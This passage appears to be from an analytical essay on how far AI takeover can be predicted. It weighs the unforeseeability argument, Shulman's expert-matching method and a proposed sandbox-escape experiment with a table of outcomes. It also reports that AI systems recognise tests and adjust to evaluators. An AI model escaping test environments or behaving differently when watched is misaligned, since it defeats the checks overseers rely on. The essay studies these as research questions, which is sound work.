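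AlphaGo before the match in Seoul is a closer comparison than Stockfish. Someone could have correctly predicted that it would beat Lee with moves nobody could name in advance, based on five games against Fan Hui and a guess about how fast the program was improving. So a correct prediction does not always need a long record. But both matches were the same game under the same rules, and no AI has yet attempted even a small takeover that could provide similar evidence.

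Carl Shulman, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, suggests a partial substitute for the missing record in an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. We can't name the software flaw that an AI would exploit or the DNA sequence of a weapon it would design, but we know something about how hacking, weapons research and power politics work. We can therefore ask how far an AI would get if it matched the people who are good at each. Shulman assumes that an AI would be at least as skilled at politics as effective human politicians, which the persuasion experiments support only for short conversations whose effects mostly faded. His method still improves on the Stockfish comparison, because tests of each ability can prove it wrong.

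### What would count as evidence

Unforeseeability supports the weak conclusion, that people shouldn't feel safe just because they cannot see how an AI would win. It is also used as positive evidence for the strong conclusion, but it can't support that conclusion alone. Similarly, an inventor who tells investors that nobody could foresee how a machine will work hasn't given them a reason to believe it will work.

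Researchers could test the rebuttal by asking security experts to list every way an AI might escape a test environment, then letting the AI try. The table shows how the result and other observations should affect each use.

| Observation | As a rebuttal | As positive evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The AI often gets out by routes missing from the experts' lists | Much stronger | Slightly stronger |
| The lists cover nearly every route that works | Much weaker | Weaker |
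| AIs carry out long, unlisted plans at the first attempt against prepared opponents | Stronger | Much stronger |
| Unlisted plans look good in simulation but usually fail in practice | Slightly weaker | Much weaker |
| General barriers keep holding as AIs become more capable | Little change | Weaker |

Experts would have to write their lists beforehand, because almost any strategy seems obvious once somebody has explained it. The Hugging Face attack would have been a useful test if OpenAI had kept such a list. Without one, nobody can say how many of the agents' methods its staff would have named.

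Good behaviour during tests is mainly evidence about an AI's goals, and it is becoming harder to interpret. Gibbs reports that Christiano said in his last lecture that AI systems can recognise when they are being tested and already adjust to what they think the evaluator wants. Passing a test is therefore weaker evidence that a system is harmless. It isn't evidence that the system has a plan either, because a harmless AI would also pass.
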